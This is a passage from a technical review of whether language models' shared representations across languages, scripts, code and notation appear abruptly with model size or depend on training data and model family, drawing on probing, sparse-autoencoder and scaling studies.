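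A slope estimated from only two models is unreliable, and its errors grow when the line is extended beyond them. The predicted 47.6% equals 1.74 times the accuracy at 3 billion parameters minus 0.74 times the accuracy at 7 billion. If the two models' errors are independent, the prediction's standard error is 1.9 times that of a single model's average. Given the earlier range of 3.0 to 8.6 points for one average, the prediction is uncertain by 6 to 16 points. The larger Qwen model also has fewer layers than the smaller one (28 against 36), so even the slope of 5.7 is not due to parameter count alone.

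The gain per doubling may also not be constant. Each doubling might instead close a fixed share of the distance to some ceiling. Such a curve passes exactly through GPT-2 XL and both Qwen models if the ceiling is 61.5% and each doubling closes 73% of the remaining distance. It explains the whole gap by size, without any jump, but it falls steeply at smaller sizes and reaches chance at about 1.1 billion parameters. An S-shaped curve could flatten out there, but it would need another adjustable number. Either way, explaining the gap by size alone requires accuracy to rise by 22 points per doubling below 3 billion parameters and by about 6 above that.

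### Why five models cannot separate size from family

The difficulty goes deeper than having few data points. Write the accuracy of model $i$ as

$$A_i = \mu_{f(i)} + \beta \log_2 N_i + \delta\,[N_i \ge 3] + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $N_i$ is the parameter count in billions, $\mu_{f(i)}$ is a level for the model's family, which absorbs its data, tokenizer and architecture, $\beta$ is the gain per doubling, and $\varepsilon_i$ is error. The bracket equals 1 for models of at least 3 billion parameters and 0 for smaller ones, so $\delta$ is the size of a jump. GPT-2 XL is the only model below 3 billion, and it is also the only member of its family. "Smaller than 3 billion" and "belongs to the GPT-2 family" therefore pick out exactly the same model. With $\beta$ at 5.7, the data fix only the sum

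$$\delta + (\mu_{\text{Qwen}} - \mu_{\text{GPT-2}}) = 14.9$$

A jump of 14.9 points fits the data perfectly if the two families are equally good. No jump fits just as well if Qwen's training recipe is worth 14.9 points more than GPT-2's. A jump of 30 points also fits if GPT-2's recipe is worth 15.1 points more than Qwen's. Adding test items or testing a hundred more models above 3 billion parameters would not narrow this down.

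Testing the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which Yuan and Su left out, would help separate the effect of training from that of scale, because it is almost exactly the size of GPT-2 XL. If the missing 15 points come from GPT-2's training recipe, this model should score about 47%. If they come from a jump between 1.6 and 3 billion parameters, it should score about 32%. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, at 0.5 billion parameters, would test the steep curve, which predicts that it would score at chance. However, Alibaba trained the previous generation's 0.5-billion model on 12 trillion tokens and the other dense models on 7 trillion, so models in the same family aren't necessarily trained on equal amounts of data.

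Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.4 points lower than Mistral-7B. At the Qwen rate, its extra billion parameters should have put it about 1 point ahead, so the difference between the two modern model families is about 7.5 points. Yuan and Su count the two models as one family. Under that grouping, accuracy within the family would fall by 33 points per doubling of parameters, which is implausible as an effect of size.

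A family effect of 7.5 points is half of what would be needed to explain the GPT-2 comparison without a real jump. But the spread among recent families is probably a poor guide to how far GPT-2 XL should fall behind. Llama, Mistral and Qwen come from the same few years, while GPT-2 XL is at least four years older, and OpenAI removed two of TriForm's three languages from its training corpus.

### What each explanation predicts for pairs of formats

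If GPT-2 XL falls short because of missing training data, the shortfall should be in pairs that involve Chinese, French or perhaps code. If it falls short because small models cannot form shared representations in general, every pair should score lower. The predictions below assume, for simplicity, that all pairs would otherwise score 47.6%.

| Pairs that carry the shortfall | Number of pairs | Shortfall in each | Accuracy on these pairs |
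|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 15 | 14.9 points | 32.7% |
| Those with Chinese, French or code | 12 | 18.6 points | 29.0% |
| Those with Chinese or French | 9 | 24.8 points | 22.8% |
| Those with Chinese | 5 | 44.7 points | 2.9% |

The last row is impossible by a small margin, because a model at chance on all Chinese pairs would lose 14.0 points on average, slightly less than the excess.

The most informative pairs are the three that link English, mathematical notation and the step-by-step layout. They stay at about 48% under the data explanations in the table but drop to about 33% under the size explanation. With the cautious error figures used earlier (11.8 points for a single pair and a correlation of 0.3 between pairs), their average has a standard error of nearly 9 points, so TriForm would need more concepts to distinguish 48% from 33% with confidence.

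The table also oversimplifies both explanations. Notation, like other languages, may have been scarce in WebText, since OpenAI removed Wikipedia, while Alibaba added a mathematics corpus to Qwen2.5's training data. If so, the data explanation predicts that GPT-2 will fall short on nearly every pair, as the size explanation does. The lack of other languages in GPT-2's corpus might affect even its English-to-notation score. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained on the same amount of English, some of which were also trained on a second language. It finds that the second language changes the relations among English concepts, even when the models are trained on separate sets of English documents. A size effect also need not be uniform, because a small model might manage the easy pairs first.

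Yuan and Su have not published the pair-level accuracies that would test these predictions. The larger CKA gain between languages fits a shortage of Chinese and French in GPT-2 XL's training data, but that model's CKA is almost as high between English, Chinese and French (0.751) as between prose, code and notation (0.756). A model trained on almost no Chinese probably doesn't relate the three languages that well. These scores are more likely due to a high null baseline, since there are only 54 texts per format.

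They do report activation patching for four pairs, counting how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stay the same after the swap.

| Patched from → into | GPT-2 XL | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| English → notation | 0.708 | 0.684 |
| English → Chinese | 0.496 | 0.343 |
| English → code | 0.221 | 0.216 |
| Code → notation | 0.255 | 0.141 |

GPT-2 XL scores higher on all four, and its English-to-Chinese score is the highest of the five models. If this high overlap means that the hidden states carry the same content, it contradicts both explanations, since having little Chinese training data or few parameters should not help. The overlap could also be high because the model predicts much the same tokens whatever the patched state contains, which is plausible for a model that barely knows Chinese. Patching in a *different* concept from the same format would separate the two cases,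 but Yuan and Su report no such control for these scores.

### Experiments that change the data and keep the size fixed

Better evidence comes from training models of one size on different data. Four sets of results are relevant, though none uses TriForm or a comparable set of reasoning concepts.

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared models each trained on one language. In the Goldfish collection, models with 5 and 10 MB of training text have 39 million parameters, and models with 100 and 1,000 MB have 125 million. The researchers gave translated sentences to pairs of models and computed CKA between their hidden states. CKA rose with every increase in data, including the two that left model size unchanged. With 1,000 MB per language, the last-layer score averaged 0.78, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the sentence pairs. GPT-2's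 10 MB of French training text would fall in the second-lowest of these data tiers.

So models a tenth the size of GPT-2 XL can arrange sentence meanings in a similar shape across languages, given enough text. They don't necessarily share a code, because CKA ignores rotation. Before the researchers fitted a rotation between the models, the nearest hidden state in the other model belonged to the right translation 0.2% of the time. Afterwards, it did 88.7% of the time. A probe trained on one model would therefore fail if applied directly to the other. For a probe to transfer between languages within a single model, training must also bring the languages into a common orientation.

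Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, show that representations shared across languages can form in a model smaller than GPT-2 XL. They trained four models of 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each, about 80% English and 20% Finnish. The share of text that placed a sentence next to its translation was 0, 1, 2 or 5%. In the middle layers of all four models, the hidden states for English and Finnish sentences overlapped heavily along their two main directions of variation. A correlation measure that allows for a linear transformation between the languages peaked at about 0.7 in every model, far above its values for shuffled pairs and for an untrained model.

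Paired translations made almost no difference to the finished models, so not every change in the data matters. Their main possible benefit was an earlier start to sharing during training. But all four models were trained on around 40 billion tokens of Finnish, thousands of times more than the amount of French in GPT-2's training data. With that much text in a second language, 1.4 billion parameters were enough for substantial sharing between two unrelated languages.

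The tokenizer also differs between GPT-2 and Qwen. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) isolated its effect by training 39 models of about 1 billion parameters on one or two languages, with a fixed vocabulary of 64,000 tokens. One tokenizer spread that vocabulary over 419 languages, and others concentrated it on twenty, five or two. They measured alignment as the share of sentences whose hidden state was closest to that of their true translation, in both directions. Concentrating the vocabulary on fewer languages raised this share substantially in layers 0 to 8. For English and German, the share first reached 90% at layer 10 instead of layer 13.

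In the later layers, alignment was high under every tokenizer. If Yuan and Su's accuracies come from each model's best layer, as is common, a better tokenizer might mostly make that layer come earlier and do less to raise its accuracy. The tokenizer alone is therefore unlikely to account for 15 points, although even the 419-language vocabulary probably suited Chinese better than GPT-2's does. The same experiments show that better alignment need not improve the model. The benefit of training on a second language, measured by how well the model predicted text in the first, stayed within half a percentage point of its average under all four tokenizers.

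There is less evidence about code. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) varies the share of code in the training data, either holding the total at 132 billion tokens, so that code replaces ordinary text, or holding ordinary text at 132 billion tokens and adding code. This distinction matters when comparing GPT-2 with Qwen, because Qwen was trained on more code and more prose. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pools results from existing models, checks them with 460-million-parameter models, and puts the best share of code for natural-language tasks at 15 to 25%. Both papers measure task performance, so they make it plausible that code affects how a model handles prose, but they don't test whether prose and code share a representation.

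### Frequency, and the case for size

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) suggests how data and size could work together. For each factual relation they studied, such as country and capital, Merullo, Smith and colleagues fitted a linear map from the hidden state of the subject ("France") to that of the object ("Paris"). They then used the map to edit the subject's hidden state and checked whether the model's answer changed to the intended object. The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object occurred together in the training data.

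Success rates rose above 90% once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. These thresholds did not depend on when in training a model reached them. Three models are too few to establish a law, as Merullo and colleagues point out, and all the facts were in English. But if shared codes for reasoning concepts follow a similar rule, corpus size matters a great deal. An expression that appears once in 10 million tokens occurs about 1,000 times in a corpus of 10 billion tokens and 1.8 million times in one of 18 trillion.

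The thresholds also suggest that size matters, since OLMo-1B needed about four times as many examples as OLMo-7B. A relation with 2,000 co-occurrences would have a clean linear form in OLMo-7B but probably not in OLMo-1B, while one with 10,000 would have it in both. When the effect of size depends on the amount of data in this way, a gap between models can't be divided into fixed shares for size and data. The split into 5.2 and 14.9 points assumes that size adds the same amount whatever the data, and that assumption is most doubtful for GPT-2 XL, which had a small training corpus.

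There are other reasons to think that size matters. Radford and colleagues report that GPT-2 XL still underfitted WebText, meaning that it had not learned all it could from that corpus. Their largest model answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as their smallest, though both were trained on the same text. The small models described above succeeded with translated sentences, but concepts such as De Morgan's laws and confounding variables may require a larger model. A model with 1.5 billion parameters might represent "the cat is asleep" the same way in English and French, yet have no stable representation of a contrapositive in *any* format, however much logic its training data contained.

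Still, the evidence suggests that training data explains the larger part of the excess. GPT-2 XL lacked most of the training text that two of the six formats require, and models of about its size do share content across languages when trained on multilingual text. Leino and Tiedemann's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that small models are generally unable to form shared representations. Small models may still have a narrower limit that applies only to code, notation or difficult concepts.

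To demonstrate such a limit, researchers could train models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on the same mixture, rich in Chinese, French, code and notation, and keep adding text until the smaller model's cross-format accuracy stopped rising. If it levelled off well below the larger model's, including on the pair of English and notation, more data could not close the gap. Researchers would also have to report within-format accuracy, because if that were low too, the small model would lack the concepts themselves, and the result would be weak evidence about sharing. None of the fixed-size experiments on shared representations described here includes code or notation, so this version of the size explanation is untested.

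## What happens when one family is followed from small to large?

Comparing models within one family removes most of the differences between GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-3B other than size. If size causes the jump, it should still appear within a single family. TriForm can't test this because its only same-family pair starts at 3 billion parameters. Two other studies compare formats in a single family across the relevant range, one using the two Serbian alphabets and the other using English and Japanese. Several more study related properties, such as the truth of negated statements, and some of their results look like thresholds.

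### One sentence in two alphabets

Serbian speakers write their language in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A fixed table converts one into the other without changing a word, but Gemma's tokenizer splits the two versions into entirely different tokens. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Sripad Karne used Serbian text to compare five Gemma 3 models ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

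The test set has 30 items, each with a sentence, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. All three are written in English, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic, which makes 270 texts. Google has published sparse autoencoders for all five models, and Karne used those with 65,536 features. For each text, Karne recorded which features were active at the last token in three or four layers. The table gives the overlap (shared features as a fraction of those active for either text), averaged over items and layers. Where a comparison can run in two directions (Latin to Cyrillic and the reverse), the table gives the mean of the two.

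| Serbian sentence compared with | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence, other alphabet | 0.501 | 0.537 | 0.571 | 0.624 | 0.649 |
| An unrelated sentence, other alphabet | 0.417 | 0.321 | 0.246 | 0.229 | 0.211 |
| Gap between these two | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Growth of the gap per doubling of size | | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| A paraphrase, other alphabet | 0.492 | 0.472 | 0.459 | 0.478 | 0.469 |

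The gap widens at every step, by a little less per doubling each time. Yuan and Su's proposed shift, between 1.6 and 3 billion parameters, falls inside the step from 1B to 4B. The steps on either side average 0.057 per doubling, and at that rate the gap would widen by 0.114 over these two doublings. It widens by 0.109, so the excess $J$ is slightly negative. A sudden change could still occur within this step if the gap stayed flat for the rest of it, but that change could account for at most 31% of the total widening from 270M to 27B. In TriForm, the first step accounts for 73% of the difference between the lowest and highest probing accuracy.

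More than half of the widening comes from the falling baseline, which is the overlap for unrelated sentences. From the smallest model to the largest, that overlap falls by 0.207, while the overlap for identical sentences rises by 0.148. The fall accounts for 71% of the widening up to 4B and 31% after that. If two texts activate the same number of features, an overlap of $J$ means they share $2J/(1+J)$ of them. On that assumption, the two versions of a sentence share about 67% of their active features in the 270M model, and two unrelated sentences share about 59%. In the 27B model, the figures are about 79% and 35%. The smallest model activates much the same features for any two Serbian sentences, so a high overlap in that model is weak evidence that they have the same content.

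The results for English show whether this is a general weakness of small models. The next table gives the overlap with a paraphrase minus the overlap with an unrelated sentence, which measures how well the features separate related from unrelated content.

| Paraphrase minus unrelated sentence | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Serbian, same alphabet | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
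| Serbian, other alphabet | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Other alphabet as a share of same alphabet | 56% | 78% | 82% | 88% | 89% |

In English, the 270M model separates related from unrelated sentences as well as the 27B model does. In Serbian, it does less than half as well, even when both sentences use the same alphabet. Much of the improvement with size is therefore in how well the model handles Serbian. The ratio in the last row corresponds to comparing cross-format with within-format accuracy. It rises most between 270M and 1B, but the 270M figure is unreliable because it is a ratio of two small numbers. From 1B upwards, switching alphabets reduces the separation between related and unrelated sentences by about a fifth or less.

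Overlap with a paraphrase in the other alphabet stays between 0.46 and 0.49 at every size. Karne suggests that two effects cancel out, because larger models recognise equivalent content better but also respond more to the exact choice of words. This fits the same-alphabet results, where overlap with a paraphrase falls from 0.61 to 0.50. The main result, rising overlap between a sentence and its transliteration, could come merely from features for individual words that work in both alphabets, since the two versions contain the same words in the same order. Overlap across alphabets doesn't rise for paraphrases, which change many of the words.

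Karne also reports that changing the alphabet alters the active features less than paraphrasing does, which is true of the five models on average but not of each one. At 270M parameters, the overlap is 0.50 across alphabets and 0.61 for a paraphrase in the same alphabet. The two are nearly equal at 1B (0.54 and 0.55), and at 4B the overlap across alphabets is higher (0.57 and 0.52). A test of only whether wording matters more than alphabet would therefore give different answers at 1B and 4B, although neither overlap jumps.

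Karne used only thirty items and gives no error bars. A comparison of each paraphrase with its own transliteration provides a rough repeat of the test. From the smallest model to the largest, these overlaps were 0.549, 0.547, 0.585, 0.626 and 0.645. They are within 0.014 of the originals from 1B upwards, but 0.048 higher at 270M, which removes the rise from 270M to 1B. The upward trend is solid, but the exact size of any one step is uncertain.

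The models differ in more than size. Each has its own autoencoder, and features from different autoencoders may not be equally fine-grained. The flat English row is some evidence that this doesn't explain the trend, because a change in the autoencoders should have shown up there too, unless it mainly affected Serbian. Google also trained the five sizes on different numbers of tokens, so part of the trend may come from the amount of Serbian text rather than parameter count. Finally, converting Serbian from one alphabet to the other is a letter-by-letter substitution, a much milder change of format than turning an English argument into Python.

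### English and Japanese

In *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) studied LLM-jp, a family of open models with 150 million, 440 million, 980 million, 1.8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters. All five were trained on the same corpus of 1.7 trillion tokens, including 950 billion in English and 592 billion in Japanese. Unlike GPT-2 XL, even the small models had plenty of text in both languages, so the amount of training text is less of a problem here. The two largest models are close in size to GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-3B.

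Inaba and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer, model size and stage of training they examined, each with 32,768 features. For each feature, they collected the tokens that activated it strongly. If more than 90% of these came from one language, they assigned the feature to that language. Otherwise, they called it mixed.

A mixed feature doesn't necessarily carry shared meaning, because a feature that responds to random tokens is mixed as well. They therefore also computed a score for how closely the activating tokens are related:

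$$R = 1 - \frac{H_{\text{semantic}}}{H_{\text{token}}}$$

$H_{\text{token}}$ is the entropy of the activating tokens, which is high when many tokens activate the feature about equally often. $H_{\text{semantic}}$ is the entropy after grouping tokens with similar meanings. Suppose "dog" accounts for 50% of a feature's activations, "cat" for 40% and "hat" for 10%. If "dog" and "cat" form one group, $R$ is 0.66. If all three formed one group, $R$ would be 1. A feature that is both mixed and high in $R$ is a good candidate for a shared code.

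In the middle of the 3.7B model, features went through three stages during training. Up to about 0.4 billion tokens, most were mixed-language but had no coherent meaning. Between 0.4 and 4 billion tokens, they became coherent and specific to one language. After that, only about 0.2% of the way through the full training run of about 2 trillion tokens, mixed-language features became more common again and stayed coherent. One of them responded to "assign", "assigned" and the Japanese word for "assign".

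The 150M model at first followed the same course as the 3.7B model, with features separating by language. Their middle layers diverged after 4 billion tokens, when the larger model began to align English and Japanese. Inaba and colleagues conclude that, across the five sizes, larger models align the two languages more strongly, and they describe this as a difference of degree.

This comparison controls better for data, but it still depends on autoencoders. Each autoencoder rebuilt a hidden state from exactly 32 active features, regardless of model size. A wider hidden state may lose more detail under that limit, and what remains may be more general and so more likely to apply to both languages. The features also describe single tokens or short phrases, so the result is more about shared vocabulary than shared reasoning.

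### Letters in a word, with and without a question

A property may become easier to read from larger models only in some layers or for some kinds of input. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) tested this for spelling in *Character Information in Language Models*. They measured the effect of size at several points in the network, across 16 open models from seven families with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All their prompts are in English, so they did not test transfer between formats.

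The study compared prompts that ask for a property of a word ("The last letter of the word 'cat' is") with neutral sentences that contain the word ("The word 'cat' appears in this sentence"). Linear probes were trained on the word's tokens in the neutral sentence and on the final token of both prompts. The test words never appeared in a probe's training set, which avoids TriForm's problem of testing on translations of the training texts. The study also subtracted from each probe's accuracy that of the best predictor using only simple properties of the word, such as its length and which letters it contains.

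In all 16 models, the word's own tokens encoded its first letter, last letter and most frequent letter better than this baseline. About 70% of that signal was already present in the token embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. The signal did not grow reliably with model size. Its correlation with the logarithm of parameter count was 0.47 for the last letter (p = 0.066) and close to zero or slightly negative for the first and most frequent letters.

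Asking a question added a signal at the final token, and this signal did grow with model size. Acharya and colleagues report slopes per tenfold increase in parameters, which the table converts to percentage points per doubling. Each slope measures how much the difference between the question and the neutral sentence grew, with no demonstrations in the prompt.

| Property asked for | All models | Within families | Early layers only | Late layers only |
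|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter | 3.8 | 3.8 | −0.4 | 4.9 |
| Most frequent letter | 5.8 | 5.2 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| Letter at a given position | 4.2 | 4.8 | −0.3 | 4.2 |
| Letter before a given letter | 2.8 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 2.7 |

The slopes within families are about as large as those across all models, so differences between developers don't produce the trend. The within-family slopes are also close to the slope between the two Qwen models in TriForm, 5.7 points per doubling, although the tasks are unrelated. The growth comes from the second half of the network, and the early layers (the first quarter) show none.

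Two counting tasks did not follow this pattern. Acharya and colleagues had to rebuild them after finding that a word's length or repeated letters gave away much of the answer. The rebuilt versions worked, but the effect of asking the question did not grow significantly with model size in either.

In small models, the final token holds less information about the last letter than the word's own tokens do, but in large models it holds more. Qwen3-0.6B's probe scored 25.7 points above the baseline at the final token and 30.7 at the word, while Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 scored 43.4 and 34.4. The order reverses with scale, as it did with the Serbian alphabets, and the final token gains about 2.7 points on the word with each doubling of model size. Because the analysis fits straight lines, it shows that the gap changes with size but doesn't test whether it changes abruptly.

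TriForm's examples are mostly statements that contain no question, and Yuan and Su read them at the last token. This resembles the neutral sentence, where the letter signal at the final token stayed flat or fell with size. Yet Qwen's accuracy on TriForm rises 7 points between its two sizes. The most likely reason for the difference is that a concept such as modus ponens helps predict how a text continues, whereas the last letter of "cat" rarely does. Adding a question about the rule's name to TriForm's examples could show whether questions increase the effect of size there too.

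### Truth under negation

The change looks more abrupt in one study of Llama models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell true from false affirmative statements, then tested them on negated ones. They used six topics from a collection that Bürger and colleagues compiled, partly from earlier work by Marks and Tegmark. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, and counted a topic as a success if its AUROC was above the chance level of 50%.

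| Model | Topics on which the probe transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

In Llama 2, going from 7B to 13B parameters, less than one doubling, raises the number of topics from zero to four. In Llama 3.1, going from 8B to 70B, more than three doublings, adds only one topic. Parameter count can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B matches the larger Llama-2-13B, and further training of the same 70B model adds another topic. Bao and colleagues attribute the trend to general capability, which covers both size and training.

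Counting successes also exaggerates small changes. Let $g$ and $p$ be the lengths of Bürger and colleagues' two directions, the general one and the one that flips with negation. If they are at right angles and the scores for true and for false statements both have a normal spread $s$, a probe trained on affirmative statements gets

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(g^2 - p^2)}{s}\right)$$

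on negated ones, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take $g^2 + p^2 = 1$ and $s = 0.1$. If $g^2$ rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the AUROC rises from 8% to 92%. A topic can thus go from clear failure to clear success when the balance between two directions shifts by a tenth.

The comparison also depends on the single layer chosen for each model. Bao and colleagues picked the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. This method clearly identified a layer in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama-2-7B, only one topic, Spanish-English translation, had a clear peak, so layer 12 was a nearly arbitrary choice for the other topics. Poulis and colleagues' layer-by-layer results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much the choice of layer can matter.

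This is only indirect evidence, because negation is not a change of format. Bao and colleagues did test a change of format, from plain statements to questions with answers, and report that the probes carried over well. But they tested it only in Llama-3.1-8B, so the result can't show a trend with size.

### The step from 410 million to 1 billion parameters in Pythia

The Pythia family avoids more confounds than any of the families above because the research group EleutherAI trained every size on the same text in the same order. Other researchers can add models to the series under the same conditions. *Learning to Read Out*, for example, adds four 31-million-parameter models trained on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data in the original order.

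Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used Pythia to study binding, which means keeping track of what belongs to what. Each prompt lists six pairs, such as a person and a task, followed by distracting text, and ends with a request for one person's task. The pairs are new in every prompt, so the model can't rely on associations learned in training. They then test whether a probe can read the correct task from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Guessing among the six listed tasks would be correct 16.7% of the time.

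After full training, probes on the middle layer had accuracies near 16.7% at 160M and 410M parameters, and 65 to 71% at 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B. Accuracy rose by roughly 50 points from 410M to 1B, about 1.3 doublings in size, and by at most 6 points over the next 2.8 doublings. With a few hundred test prompts, the standard error of each accuracy is about 3 points. The rise between 410M and 1B meets the definition of a jump if it isn't due to chance variation between training runs, which is possible because each size has only one run.

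A poor choice of layer does not explain the failure at 410M, because accuracy stayed between 6 and 15% throughout training even when the layer was chosen on separate data. The plateau above 1B is less certain. A second implementation, where the layer was also chosen on separate data, reached 97% at 1.4B, so the larger models may have scored similarly partly because the middle layer was used.

The neighbouring models also differ in shape. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives their parameter counts without the embeddings. A standard layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ parameters, so dividing a model's count by $12d^2$ gives its approximate depth.

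| Model | Parameters without embeddings | Width | Layers | Next-token loss | Binding probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 302 million | 1,024 | 24 | 2.896 | near 17% |
| Pythia-1B | 806 million | 2,048 | 16 | 2.705 | 65–71% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,209 million | 2,048 | 24 | 2.593 | 65–71% |

From 410M to 1B, the width doubles and the number of layers falls by a third, so extra depth can't explain the jump. Pythia-1.4B has the same depth as the 410M model and the same width as the 1B model, and its probe accuracy matches the 1B model's. This suggests that width, or something that comes with it, is responsible. But parameter count rises as well, and the family has no narrow model with a billion parameters that could separate its effect from that of width.

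Probing accuracy jumps between 410M and 1B, but the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, improves least at that step. For each doubling of non-embedding parameters, the loss falls by 0.27 from 160M to 410M, by 0.14 from 410M to 1B and by 0.19 from 1B to 1.4B. A representation can thus become readable abruptly while the model's overall predictions improve smoothly.

OLMo-2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, does not clearly show the same pattern. Ravulapalli and Chadha report final accuracies of 2.3 times the guessing rate at 1B, 1.2 times at 7B and 1.6 times at 13B, so the smallest model scores highest. These figures are weak evidence because the 7B series stops after 34 billion training tokens, and the code that produced the OLMo-2 results is missing from the release, so outside researchers can't check how the layers were chosen. The comparison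 includes no OLMo-2 model smaller than 1B, so it can't show whether a threshold lies below that size.

All these probes were trained and tested on the same prompt layout. In one exploratory comparison at Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha used different wording and layout for training and testing. A probe trained on the hidden state just before the output chose the right task for 14% of the 193 test prompts that the fully trained model answered wrongly. In the second implementation, which did not switch layouts, a probe on a well-chosen layer had recovered 95% of the model's errors. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the test with new layouts used a worse layer and only 20 training examples per task. Still, the 14% figure is the only result here that combines binding with a change of format, and it provides no evidence that the code carries over.

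A second threshold appears in the same place. In *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, a 2026 conference paper, Xu studied seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The unembedding matrix turns the last hidden state into a score for every possible next token. Xu tested whether the distances between hidden states at a given layer follow the directions this matrix reads more closely than they follow random sets of directions of the same size. At the best layer, they did in every model, by 9 to 24 standard deviations.

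In the late layers, models with a width of up to 1,024 gradually lost this alignment during training, even though their loss kept improving, while models with a width of at least 2,048 kept it. But the underlying structure survived in the narrow models too. Xu found that a few dominant directions had moved away from those that the unembedding uses, and that removing these dominant directions restored the alignment. The models on either side of the threshold therefore differ in whether a few strong directions hide the structure.

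Xu has since replaced the preprint with a different paper, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026). It shows that in all seven Pythia sizes, small changes to the final hidden state can alter the prediction far more than their effect on the full set of scores suggests. Comparing hidden states by distance can therefore miss differences that affect the model's output. This is a reason for caution about the reported threshold at a width between 1,024 and 2,048, which is based on distances.

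Other features of Pythia's geometry develop similarly in narrow and wide models. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions the hidden states effectively use and how quickly the variation falls off from one direction to the next. They found the same three phases of training in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in OLMo models from 1 to 7 billion. So whether a threshold appears at 1 billion parameters depends on the property measured.

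Neither Pythia threshold falls between 1.6 and 3 billion parameters. If the thresholds depend on parameter count, GPT-2 XL has already passed both, so they can't explain its low score on TriForm. If they depend on width, it's unclear whether GPT-2 XL has passed them, because its width is 1,600 and these comparisons include no Pythia models with widths between 1,024 and 2,048.

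## Can the measurement make a smooth change look abrupt?

A plot of accuracy against model size can show a jump even if nothing in the models changes abruptly. The jump may come from the score, the number of labels, the choice of layer, random variation in training or the spacing of the model sizes. TriForm's first step, the 20.1-point gap between GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-3B, is a useful test case for each of these explanations.

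### Bounded and thresholded scores

The dispute over scores began with what models can do, not with their hidden states. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo answered that the scoring method can produce such jumps. A benchmark may count an answer as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all $L$ tokens right with probability $p^L$. The table shows an invented case with $L$ = 20, in which each doubling of model size halves the error per token.

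| Model size | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error per token | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Whole answer correct | 1% | 12% | 36% | 60% | 78% |

The error per token falls at a constant rate, but the share of correct answers stays near zero and then shoots up.

That argument did not settle the matter, because a few abilities still appear abruptly under continuous scores, as Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) note in *Distributional Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They also describe later findings that the jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, comes from learning to answer in the required format, and that some abilities emerge at a smaller scale if researchers fine-tune the model on the task. Smaller models may therefore have had the capacity but too few examples. Zhao and colleagues offer a third explanation, discussed below, which concerns random seeds.

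Cross-format probing accuracy has a threshold of its own, because a text counts as correct only if the right concept scores highest. Suppose the right concept's score leads the others by $m$ on average, and all 18 scores vary independently with a normal spread of 1. The accuracy is then

$$A(m) = \int \phi(x-m)\,\Phi(x)^{17}\,dx$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution.

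| Average lead $m$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6% | 24% | 58% | 86% | 97% |

The same increase in the lead raises accuracy most in the middle of the range. If transfer between two formats is hard, this would hide early progress, when accuracy is near chance, and make later progress look sudden.

The effect doesn't explain TriForm's first step. The accuracies of GPT-2 XL, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B (32.7, 52.8 and 59.8%) correspond to leads of about 1.27, 1.87 and 2.07. The lead grows by 0.65 per doubling in model size in the first step and by 0.17 in the second, a ratio of 3.9. The accuracies give the same ratio because all three models lie where accuracy rises almost linearly with the lead. This calculation treats all pairs of formats alike. If GPT-2 XL is near chance on some pairs, the threshold could still matter for those.

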